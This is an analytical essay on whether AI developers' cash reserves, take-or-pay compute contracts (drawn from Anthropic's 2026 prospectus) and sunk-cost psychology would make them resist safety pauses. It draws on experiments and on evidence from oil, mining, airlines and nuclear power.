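A company with enough cash can keep paying for its compute through a pause. Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's prospectus that on June 30, 2026, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.7 billion. Only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash among non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) puts the payments due in the year from September 30 at $69.8 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure.

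**$131.7 billion ÷ $69.8 billion a year = about 1.9 years**

With no revenue and no other costs, Anthropic could pay for its compute from its reserves for nearly two years. Six weeks of payments would use about $8 billion, or 6 percent of the reserves.

But the payments will grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, under the November 10 amendment, $70.7 billion was due in the first year and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If Anthropic pays the remaining $380.9 billion evenly, it will owe about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Against this, the share offering brought in about $79.4 billion, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports another $26 billion from business partners.

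| Assumption | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|
| June reserves, payments stay at the first-year rate | 1.9 years |
| June reserves, payments rise after the first year | 1.5 years |
| June reserves plus the money raised in November, payments rise | 2.4 years |

These figures leave out most of the business. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.5 billion, including staff and sales costs as well as compute. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter. At that pace, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, which would cover nearly all of the first year's commitments but less than three fifths of each later year's payments.

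The amount that will be paid under these commitments is uncertain. AdValorem counts about $213.8 billion under arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions, so some of that may never be paid. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that the total leaves out.

Customers could keep using existing models during a training pause, so revenue would not fall to zero. Stalled growth is a greater danger to Anthropic's finances than a few weeks without training, but a long pause could help cause growth to stall. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, point out that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, for example if a rival's model pulled ahead.

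Cash reserves let a company choose when to go back to investors. If a developer with two months of cash pauses, it must raise money while its newest model is on hold and its rivals are selling theirs, whereas a developer with eighteen months of cash can finish its tests first. Reserves also make default less likely, which weakens the owners' reason to gamble.

After the offering, Amodei promised in a message quoted by Hindustan Times that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and wrote that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. Such a promise is easy to make on the day a company raises $79 billion. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and wanted the whole industry to do so.

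### When a slowdown saves money

A company short of cash may welcome a slowdown, because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion in a year and costs $1 billion to run. That year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion even though its current model is profitable. If it didn't train the next model, it would make $3 billion. Some commentators have argued for similar reasons that slowing down would benefit AI companies financially.

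Patel objected that a company that stopped training would profit for two months and then lose its margins to better models. A cash-poor developer might therefore support a joint pause but refuse to pause alone.

The saving also depends on how much of the $10 billion the company has already promised. Suppose it owes $8 billion whether or not it trains. Stopping then saves only $2 billion, and the company still loses $5 billion that year unless it finds other work for the chips. A developer in this position gains much less from a slowdown than one that has not yet signed for its next round of compute. If the payments could also bankrupt the company, its owners may prefer to release the next model early and hope it succeeds.

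## Experiments on people who have already spent the money

The owners of an indebted company may have a financial reason to keep going. Psychologists have asked whether people also continue without such a reason, simply because they have already put in money, time or effort. This tendency is called the sunk-cost effect. Researchers usually test it by giving similar people the same choice after different amounts of real or imagined spending. If nothing else differs between the groups, the past spending must explain any difference in their choices.

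*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reviewed 100 samples and separated decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about spending more to finish a project. Filling a new data center is the first kind of decision, while continuing a half-finished training run is the second, because the rest of the run takes electricity and chips that could do other work.

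### Theater tickets and mosquito nets

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an early field test at a university theater in Ohio. The ticket seller charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets $15, $13 or $8, at random. Arkes and Blumer excluded six who had bought as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, those who had paid $13 used 3.32, and those who had paid $8 used 3.29.

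A $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount did, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent. Attendance no longer differed significantly between the groups over the last five plays. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that the full price may have made people expect better plays.

Most of the later field experiments that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues review found no effect. Households in Zambia did not use more of a water purifier when they had paid more for it, and experiments with mosquito nets and extra tutoring had similar results. But a study in Ecuador found higher attendance at schools where students had to pay for their uniforms. All of these experiments compared a normal price with a discount. The team suspects that people treat a discount as a gain, and that only a price that feels like a loss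 would make them try to get their money's worth.

In an online experiment, 1,806 people paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a game of counting zeros. They knew the possible prices before buying, so they could not infer anything about the game from the price they paid. People played for an average of 13.8 minutes, and the higher cost added only 1.1 minutes. The same team also varied how long people had to watch an advertisement before a YouTube video. The longer wait had no overall effect on how long people watched the video, partly because more of them left before it started.

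### Paying to finish a failing project

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play managers making an investment. He varied whether the students were personally responsible for the first decision and whether it turned out well or badly. Students who were responsible for a failing investment put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded. The experiment helped establish the idea of escalation of commitment, but it did not vary how much the students had already spent, so it is better evidence of the effect of responsibility for a failure than of the effect of the size of a sunk cost.

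Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

Arkes and Blumer varied past spending. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the budget to finish. When 60 other students were asked about spending $1 million to start the same project from scratch, only 10 said they would.

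This difference is very large, but the two groups faced slightly different choices. For $1 million, the first would get a $10 million plane and the second a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked a third group whether to start building a $10 million plane, and again only 10 of 60 agreed. But that group would have to spend ten times as much as the students who only had to finish the plane, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the money already spent.

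In another version, students also estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 percent among those who had already invested and 34 percent among those who had not. Past spending may distort the forecast as well as the decision. If the same happens in a company, its managers could sincerely argue that a troubled project's prospects alone justify finishing it.

Other experiments have found no such effect. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, designed a computer game in which players dug for treasure on an island and could pay to sail to another. They expected players to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach, and tried eleven variations. According to Roth and colleagues, most players ignored what the journey had cost. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, also found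 no standard sunk-cost effect when people decided whether to put more money into a project. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues read those results as a sign of the reverse, that a higher first payment made people less willing to continue.

### The average effect

Roth and colleagues measure the effect as the difference between the average scores of the high-cost and low-cost groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Their average effect is 0.50, which is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the typical person who has spent more is keener to continue than about 69 percent of those who have spent less. The figure would be 54 percent for the online game, where the effect was 0.09, and 50 percent if past spending made no difference.

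The average was 0.58 for decisions about use and 0.44 for decisions about finishing, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Results varied across studies much more than chance would explain, and a few studies found the opposite effect. So the average is a poor guide to any particular decision, especially one unlike those in the experiments.

Participants were less inclined to use something the longer ago they had paid for it, but more inclined to finish a project after a long delay. If companies behave similarly, the pressure to fill a data center should be greatest soon after the company pays for it, although a monthly bill might keep renewing that pressure. The pressure to finish a long research program would grow over time.

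### Waste, self-justification and closeness to completion

People may continue because stopping feels wasteful. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's fast press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had just spent the $200,000 on another press, only 43 of 81 did, even though the $10,000 press promised the same percentage improvement in both cases. Here the dislike of waste led people to spend less. A company with new chips might be slow to replace them with better ones for the same reason.

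*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of a 1996 paper by Arkes, reproduced two of its three studies. In one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

Self-justification means continuing in order to show oneself or others that the original decision was right. It should therefore affect mainly the people who made that decision, and mainly when it turns out badly. Many safety pauses don't fit this description, because the model may be a commercial success, and an executive who halts it does not have to admit that building it was a mistake.

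The effect of past spending is easy to confuse with the effect of being close to completion, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually almost finished. In an experiment by Garland that Roth and colleagues summarize, participants' willingness to spend more rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. Later studies that varied spending and completion separately cast doubt on how much past spending alone matters.

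Finishing can also be the right choice. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and after spending half of that, the company learns that the model will be worth only $30 million. It should stop, because the rest of the run would cost $50 million. If it learns this after spending $90 million, it should finish, because the last $10 million buys a model worth $30 million.

The three motives predict different things for an AI company:

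| Motive | Half-finished training run | New data center | Finished but unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding waste | Finish, unless the run can resume later without losing work | Keep the chips busy with any useful work | Release it, or at least use it inside the company |
| Self-justification | Those who approved the run continue it when early results disappoint | Those who ordered the building defend it if demand is weak, perhaps by ordering more | Those who backed the model want a release to prove its worth |
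| Closeness to completion | Pressure grows toward the end of the run | Pressure to finish construction, but not to use the building afterward | Little pressure, unless staff see release as the finish line |

None of these motives requires a company to use a new data center for training frontier models. Using it to serve customers would satisfy the wish to avoid waste and, if it earned enough, would also justify the decision to build it. The case for a psychological effect is stronger for a training run that is nearly done, or for a finished model that nobody may use.

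Using capacity that is already paid for often makes sense, so a busy data center is not evidence of the effect either. Arkes and Blumer give the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He raised output by 25 percent, which added only 2 percent to his costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for much more than the added cost.

### What reduced the effect

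If people escalate to justify themselves, a company could give the decision to continue to someone who did not make the original one. Two experiments with 208 people, published in 2024, give this idea some support. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester report in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* that participants escalated most when they had set the goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it, and least when they had inherited it, but that responsibility did not explain the difference.

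A new decision-maker may still dislike waste. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline as somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) recommended finishing the plane, compared with 85 percent of those who imagined running the company themselves. Of 37 students asked about starting such a plane from scratch, only 2 recommended it. Replacing the executive who ordered a training run might therefore remove only a small part of the pressure to finish it.

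Some evidence also suggests that setting limits in advance helps people stop. Roth and colleagues cite experiments in which people with a budget became less willing to continue. But in Garland's experiment, people became more willing to continue as they used up the budget, so a limit may have little effect until a project reaches it. These experiments also tested limits on spending. A dangerous model can be well within budget, so a company's rule to stop if a model fails a safety test would need other evidence to support it.

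Roth and colleagues also report that people escalated less when they had information about opportunity costs, meaning what the same money could earn elsewhere. For an AI company, that information could be a written estimate of what its chips would earn from customers during a pause.

Separate review has less support. Roth and colleagues suggest making managers justify their decisions to outsiders, or dividing responsibility among several people, but they do not test either idea. Reviewers who belong to the project may make matters worse. In a 2022 study that Nickel and colleagues summarize, recommendations from the team made entrepreneurs more likely to persist with losing projects, and the effect was stronger among experienced entrepreneurs.

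Teaching people about sunk costs did little. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips that they had paid for, one costing $100 and a more enjoyable one costing $50. About a third chose the expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics. (Price may have influenced this choice for other reasons, because in another version, where the trips were free prizes, about half the students still chose the one worth $100.)

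Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* that the effect was smaller when continuing would hurt other people. Executives who believe that a model could cause serious harm may therefore find it easier to disregard what they spent on it. Those who think the danger is remote would not have that help, and the airplane forecasts suggest that past spending can make people more optimistic.

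### From students to executives

None of these experiments tested AI executives deciding whether to pause training or delay a release. Most used students and imaginary money. Only three of the 100 samples that Roth and colleagues analyzed consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions.

The evidence on experienced people is mixed. Roth and colleagues describe bank employees who showed the sunk cost effect when choosing between holidays, and a study in which people who knew the type of decision well did not show it. Accountants and MBA students also made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a real estate project. Across all the samples, familiarity with economic decisions made no significant difference, but the review included so few professionals that it could easily have missed one.

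Nickel and colleagues published two experiments in 2026, with 302 innovation managers in total, on how an earlier mistake affects the next decision. Managers who had dropped a project that later proved promising expected to regret doing so again. This made those who focus strongly on possible gains more likely to continue with the next failing project. Managers who had persisted too long expected to regret persisting again, and some of them became quicker to stop. An executive who once held back a model and then watched a rival succeed with a similar one might therefore resist the next delay, even if it would cost little.

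A company's decision also involves more people and more money than any of these experiments. Boards decide as groups, and researchers have found escalation in groups as well as individuals. Lenders can refuse to fund more spending. Executives make similar decisions repeatedly and can learn from the results, but unlike students answering a questionnaire, they may have their careers at stake. Nobody knows whether an effect measured with theater tickets grows, shrinks or disappears when the sum is $10 billion.

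The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of the sunk cost fallacy come mostly from organizations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does.

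## Evidence from other industries with costly plants

Economists can use company records to test whether past spending makes organizations persist with a project, but the records are hard to interpret. A company that paid a high price for something usually expected a lot from it, and that optimism, rather than the money spent, may be why it later refuses to give it up. Economists therefore look for events that changed a cost, or the reward for waiting, but left the rest of the company's situation much the same.

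### Takeovers that became more expensive by chance

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies takeovers that companies pay for with their own shares. In many of these deals, the buyer promises a fixed number of shares, and the deal closes about 105 days later on average. If the stock market rises in the meantime, the buyer pays more for the same business. For example, if the buyer promises 10 million shares when they trade at $50, and they then rise 8.5 percent with the market, the cost grows from $500 million to $542.5 million, though nobody has learned anything new about the business.

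Guenzel compared 279 US acquisitions that the buyers later sold off entirely with similar ones that they kept. In deals that did not fix the price in dollars, a rise in the market before closing increased what the buyer paid. An increase of 8.5 percentage points in the market's return over that period, roughly the gap between a low and a high return in the sample, reduced the rate of later sales by 8 to 9 percent. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 buyers would normally have sold in a given year, 91 or 92 would have sold after paying the higher price. Market movements had no such effect when they could not change the price, either because they came after closing or because the deal fixed the price in dollars.

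The effect shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the chief executive who made the deal left. This is better evidence for handing a decision to someone new than students' answers about an unfinished airplane. The effect was also stronger at companies with easier access to money. A developer with large cash reserves may therefore be able to keep a bad investment that a poorer company would have to give up.

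However, selling a business is a permanent exit, while a company that pauses training keeps its data center. Guenzel also measured only whether buyers kept a business, but the worry about compute is closer to whether buyers who paid more ran the business harder.

### Oil wells that could wait

A shale oil well requires two large payments. Drilling costs about $3.5 million, and fracturing the rock, which starts production, costs about the same. A company can leave the well idle between the two steps for almost nothing. The drilling cost is sunk by then, so shale wells are a good test of whether companies rush to use what they have already paid for.

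In late 2014 the price of oil collapsed, but the price for later delivery fell much less. By February 2015, oil for delivery in six months cost 11 percent more than oil for immediate delivery. Companies could agree on the higher price in advance and leave the oil in the ground until delivery. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) examines how 69 companies responded, and an earlier draft gives details for 3,557 wells.

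Most companies waited about a month longer to start production than they had the year before, but the most indebted 20 percent did not. Starting a month too early cost these indebted companies about $124,000 per well, or 5 percent of the well's value.

The companies with less debt had also spent millions on each well, but they left wells idle for longer when that was more profitable, so a large sunk cost did not by itself make them hurry.

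The difference is probably due to lenders. Banks that lend against oil reserves review many of these loans about every six months, and they count a producing well as better security than an idle one. Heavily indebted companies started production at 22 percent of the wells they had drilled the previous autumn in the month before a review, compared with 9 percent in the month after it. For other companies, the figures were 12 and 7 percent. The companies are unlikely to have started the wells to raise quick cash, because fracturing a well cost at least ten times what it could earn in a month.

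Gilje and colleagues had no event that assigned debt to companies at random, so they compared wells within the same six-mile squares. This removes most differences in geology but does not rule out differences in management. The companies may also have gained more from a larger loan than they lost on the wells. Rigsby (2020) is more favorable to loans tied to reserves, finding that companies with them produced more oil over five years than companies without them. In Rigsby's account, the loans encourage companies to drill good wells.

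The equivalent for an AI developer would be hurrying a release before a loan review or a share sale, because lenders and investors value a model that is earning money more than one still in testing. If debt affects release dates in this way, evidence of it would most likely appear in the weeks before a refinancing.

### Gold mines that stay open

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 to test whether owners behaved as real options theory predicts. The theory predicts that owners will tolerate some losses before closing a mine and will wait for more than a small recovery in the gold price before reopening it.

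The mines broadly behaved this way. As the price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. With all other variables at their averages, the chance of being open the next year was 91.5 percent for an open mine and 16 percent for a closed one.

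The cost of stopping and starting discourages a company from beginning a pause, but it can also make a long pause outlast the problem that caused it. A developer that gave up its chips and let its training team go might stay out of frontier training even after solving the safety problem.

Moel and Tufano also came close to testing whether an expensive plant is harder to shut. They found no clear relation between a mine's construction cost and whether it stayed open. But they had construction costs for only about half of the mines, and they used them as a rough proxy for the cost of closing, which they couldn't observe. With such limited data, they could have missed a real effect of past spending.

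Whether a mine stayed open also depended on the rest of its owner's business. An open mine was 96.2 percent likely to stay open if its owner's other mines had average running costs, and 92.6 percent likely if those costs were well above average. Shared facilities didn't seem to explain this, since mines in other states mattered as much as mines nearby. Moel and Tufano suspected that companies with profits elsewhere were slower to shut a mine that was losing money. Similarly, a company with a profitable search or advertising business could keep an unprofitable AI cluster running, though it could equally afford to leave one idle.

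Another weakness of the mine study is that it relies on owners' stated reasons for closing and found only 86 closings and 10 reopenings that were clearly economic.

### Safety when money is short

Unlike these studies, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) measured harm. It used injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. A rise in debt equal to about 22 percent of a company's assets was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries at the same workplace the following year, and with 6.5 percent more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

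Cohn and Wardlaw warn that these figures are not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore examined three events that gave some companies more or less cash than others:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut encouraged companies to bring foreign profits home.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans were coming due.
- Throughout the period, changes in the oil price affected how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

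The results broadly agreed. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. The oil test is the weakest of the three because it covers only 19 companies.

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Some precautions also reduce output. For example, factories often ban the use of a faulty machine until it is repaired, which keeps it out of service longer. Holding back a model until engineers understand a fault is a similar precaution.

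Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links worse safety to the cost-cutting that creditors impose after a company breaks the terms of a loan. However, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, discussed by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. That study was smaller and counted violations, so it could have missed cuts that made work more dangerous without breaking a rule.

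Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower operating profits in one year tended to have more accidents the next, especially the small and midsize airlines in the sample. Using the previous year's profits avoids counting losses caused by the accidents themselves. Poor management could still have caused both the low profits and the accidents. Accidents were also rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, and most killed nobody, so the data could not show much about the worst disasters.

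### Reactors that ran more and stayed safe

American nuclear plants showed the opposite pattern. After electricity markets opened to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

Deregulation and the concentration of ownership were associated with a rise of about 10 percent in the operating efficiency of nuclear reactors, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Generation increased after the sales, and safety improved. In a summary for general readers, Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

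The reactors did not change hands at random, and those with new owners might have improved anyway. Severe accidents are also so rare that a small increase in their likelihood would not show up in the data. Hausman's measures can show whether a plant had fewer minor problems, but this is reassuring about severe accidents only if the same habits prevent both.

The likely explanation is that safety problems stop reactors, and a stopped reactor earns nothing. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, an outage costs its owner $1.2 million in sales each day, or $36 million over a month. A regulated utility could often recover its costs through the prices that regulators allowed, but an independent producer had to absorb the loss. Producers that wanted to keep their reactors running therefore had a reason not to skimp on maintenance.

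### Why the results differ

The airlines and factories with worse records were often short of money, while the new reactor owners had more to gain from each hour of operation. An owner who earns more from a working plant has good reason to pay for maintenance, but a company short of money may be unable to afford it, even when it would pay for itself.

Consistent with this, Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate, so owners seem to pay for much of the harm eventually. But that cost comes later than the saving. Hausman noted in 2014 that some reactors might have trouble making a profit in the long run, and the good safety record after the sales is weak evidence about how the owner of such a reactor would behave.

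It also matters who pays for an accident. A serious one can destroy the reactor, which is a huge loss for its owner, but the owner doesn't pay for everything. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) studied the Price-Anderson Act, which sets how much accident coverage US plants must maintain (about $660 million at the time) and limits what the industry owes beyond that. In a factory injury, by contrast, the worker bears much of the harm while the employer keeps its machines.

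Nuclear owners also face an unusually strong regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down, and the industry runs its own inspection body. Airlines had a federal safety regulator too, and the less profitable ones still had more accidents, so inspection can't be the whole explanation. Rose suggested that the airline regulator could use such findings to decide where to concentrate its inspections. Officials who oversee AI could likewise pay closer attention to developers in financial trouble.

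### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Nuclear reactor | Gold mine or idle shale well | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost during a stoppage | Gone for good | Mostly postponed | Gone for good |
| Useful life | Decades | Until the gold or oil runs out | A few years |
| Other work during a stoppage | None | None | Serving customers or other research |
| Effect of a serious accident on the equipment | Can destroy it | Can damage or close it | Often none |
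| Outside inspection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

Idle time costs AI companies more because their equipment has a shorter life. Six weeks is about 0.3 percent of a reactor's first 40-year license, but 2.3 percent of the life of a chip, assuming it lasts five years. The indebted oil companies hurried even though their oil would not have deteriorated if they had waited. A developer with similar debts and chips that are losing value should feel more pressure to keep those chips running.

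A data center can do work other than frontier training, whereas a gold mine can only produce gold. The reluctance to close mines is therefore a better guide to whether a company would shut a data center than to whether it would pause a training run. A finished model awaiting release is more like the drilled well, since the company has already paid most of the cost and is choosing when to start earning. But the oil companies expected a higher price if they waited, while a developer usually expects a lower one because rivals are catching up.

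The nuclear result is the hardest to apply to AI. A fault that endangers a reactor often stops it too, so an owner who wants more output has a reason to find the fault, but an AI model can behave dangerously while the servers run normally and customers keep paying. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first, and the developer's chips still work. Lawsuits and lost customers might later cost the developer a great deal, but possibly much less than the total damage.

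Commercial pressure should work better against ordinary failures than against rare disasters that mostly harm outsiders. If a model is often unavailable or gives customers wrong answers, the developer loses revenue quickly and has good reason to fix it. The developer has less reason to prevent the rare disasters, so inspectors would have to do more to prevent them. The US government intervened over a single model when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and it had nothing like the permanent inspection that supports an order to close a reactor.

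The findings on injuries and airlines probably apply better, at least to developers that are short of money. Such a company might never have to decide whether to pause, because it could first cut the testing and safety research that would have shown a pause was needed.

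## What AI companies' filings show they must pay

Whether an AI developer is more like the indebted oil companies or the ones that could afford to wait depends on what it owes. The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and amended on November 2 and 10. OpenAI has also filed a prospectus, but confidentially, so outsiders know much less about its contracts.

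### Anthropic's contracts

All the amounts below except Google's minimum come from Tom's Hardware's reading of the October filing. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that the November 2 amendment raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
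|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five years; some capacity started in 2026, more follows from 2027 | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
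| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for a material breach or capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |

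The Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals are take-or-pay contracts. CNA quotes Anthropic's description of the Google terms from a September draft: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A material breach means the supplier has seriously broken the contract, so Anthropic's own wish to stop training, for safety or any other reason, doesn't release the company.

The reported terms set a minimum Anthropic must spend, but not necessarily on training. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so it can meet the minimum by serving customers or running safety experiments.

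The cost of a pause also depends on when Google compares Anthropic's spending with the minimum. Spread evenly over the contract's 88 months, $121.3 billion is about $1.4 billion a month. If Google compares them only in 2033, Anthropic could use less during a six-week pause and more afterward without owing anything extra. If Google compares them monthly, Anthropic would have to pay for the shortfall at once.

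Anthropic has less flexibility under the Broadcom leases. Once all the equipment is in place, it must pay rent of about $2.7 billion a month, or $161.2 billion over five years, however much it uses the equipment.

SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, offers much easier terms. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which should be in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. After that, if Anthropic gave 90 days' notice, it would owe about $9.3 billion more, or 8 percent of the $120.5 billion headline figure. This is the easiest contract for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceXAI can give notice too, so it also gives Anthropic the least assurance that the chips will be available when it wants to resume.

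Much of Anthropic's flexibility comes from its SpaceXAI contract, which could end on three months' notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceXAI's share is about $37 billion, more than a third of the total.

Short-term purchases have also kept Anthropic's bill fairly flexible so far. Infobae reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded its contracted capacity, at much higher prices than in its long contracts. According to Observer, compute and infrastructure cost 58 percent of revenue that quarter, or about $9.8 billion, so short-term compute made up roughly half the bill.

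That share should fall as the leases begin. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centers. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* expects this to help control operating costs but make the company more capital-intensive. Anthropic would replace expensive capacity it can give up fairly soon with cheaper capacity it must pay for over five years.

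### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at between $417 billion and $900.9 billion. The totals differ because Anthropic signed or enlarged some contracts during the autumn, and because the reports don't all count the same commitments.

| Total | Made public in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Expected spending with six partners, including deals Anthropic can cancel |
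| $417 billion | October 26 | Contracts to rent chips and servers, excluding some cancelable or planned deals |
| $807 billion | October 26 | Journalists' sum of the deals named in the prospectus, using the top of each range |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same total, updated |

Anthropic's $518 billion total consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Without SpaceXAI and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, which matches Reuters' statement that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of the total, or would have to pay it regardless of use.

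Three changes explain the increase from $518 billion to $807 billion. The Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI deals grew by $52.9 billion between the September draft and the October filing. The later total adds $85.9 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, and up to $150 billion for TPUs that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

**$518.2 + $52.9 + $85.9 + $150.0 = $807.0 billion**

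*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) attributes the $807 billion to a New York Times tally. MarketWatch reached the same figure. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating the journalists' sum as fixed liabilities.

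Sources disagree about when the $417 billion in commitments was made. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* presents it as the value of agreements that existed on December 31, 2025. But Tom's Hardware found only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments at that date, excluding equipment leases, and $265.6 billion six months later. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the $417 billion as commitments made since late 2025, which fits the Tom's Hardware figures better.

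Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion leaves out most of the TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031. If it also leaves out the AMD deal, which has no fixed price, the other deals in the table account for at most $644 billion of the total, and at least $250 billion must come from other contracts. Some of these are probably long leases on data centers, because the total runs to 2045 while the named deals end by 2036.

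About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or carries termination rights. The SpaceXAI contract and the conditional part of the Lambda contract could account for $155.4 billion of that. Anthropic has little power to avoid paying the remaining $681.6 billion, or 76 percent of the total. That share is close to the 80 percent in the September draft, but the dollar amount is much larger.

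The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 matters more for a training pause in 2027 than these totals do. It is about 8 percent of the latest total, roughly half of which falls due after 2030.

### Plans that are not yet contracts

Announcements often combine plans and contracts in one figure, although a company can usually drop a plan more cheaply than a contract. OpenAI's Stargate is a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, so the figure doesn't measure OpenAI's debts. OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, the British part of its plans. How much such a pause saves depends on whether the developer has already signed leases and ordered equipment. OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio is much harder to get out of.

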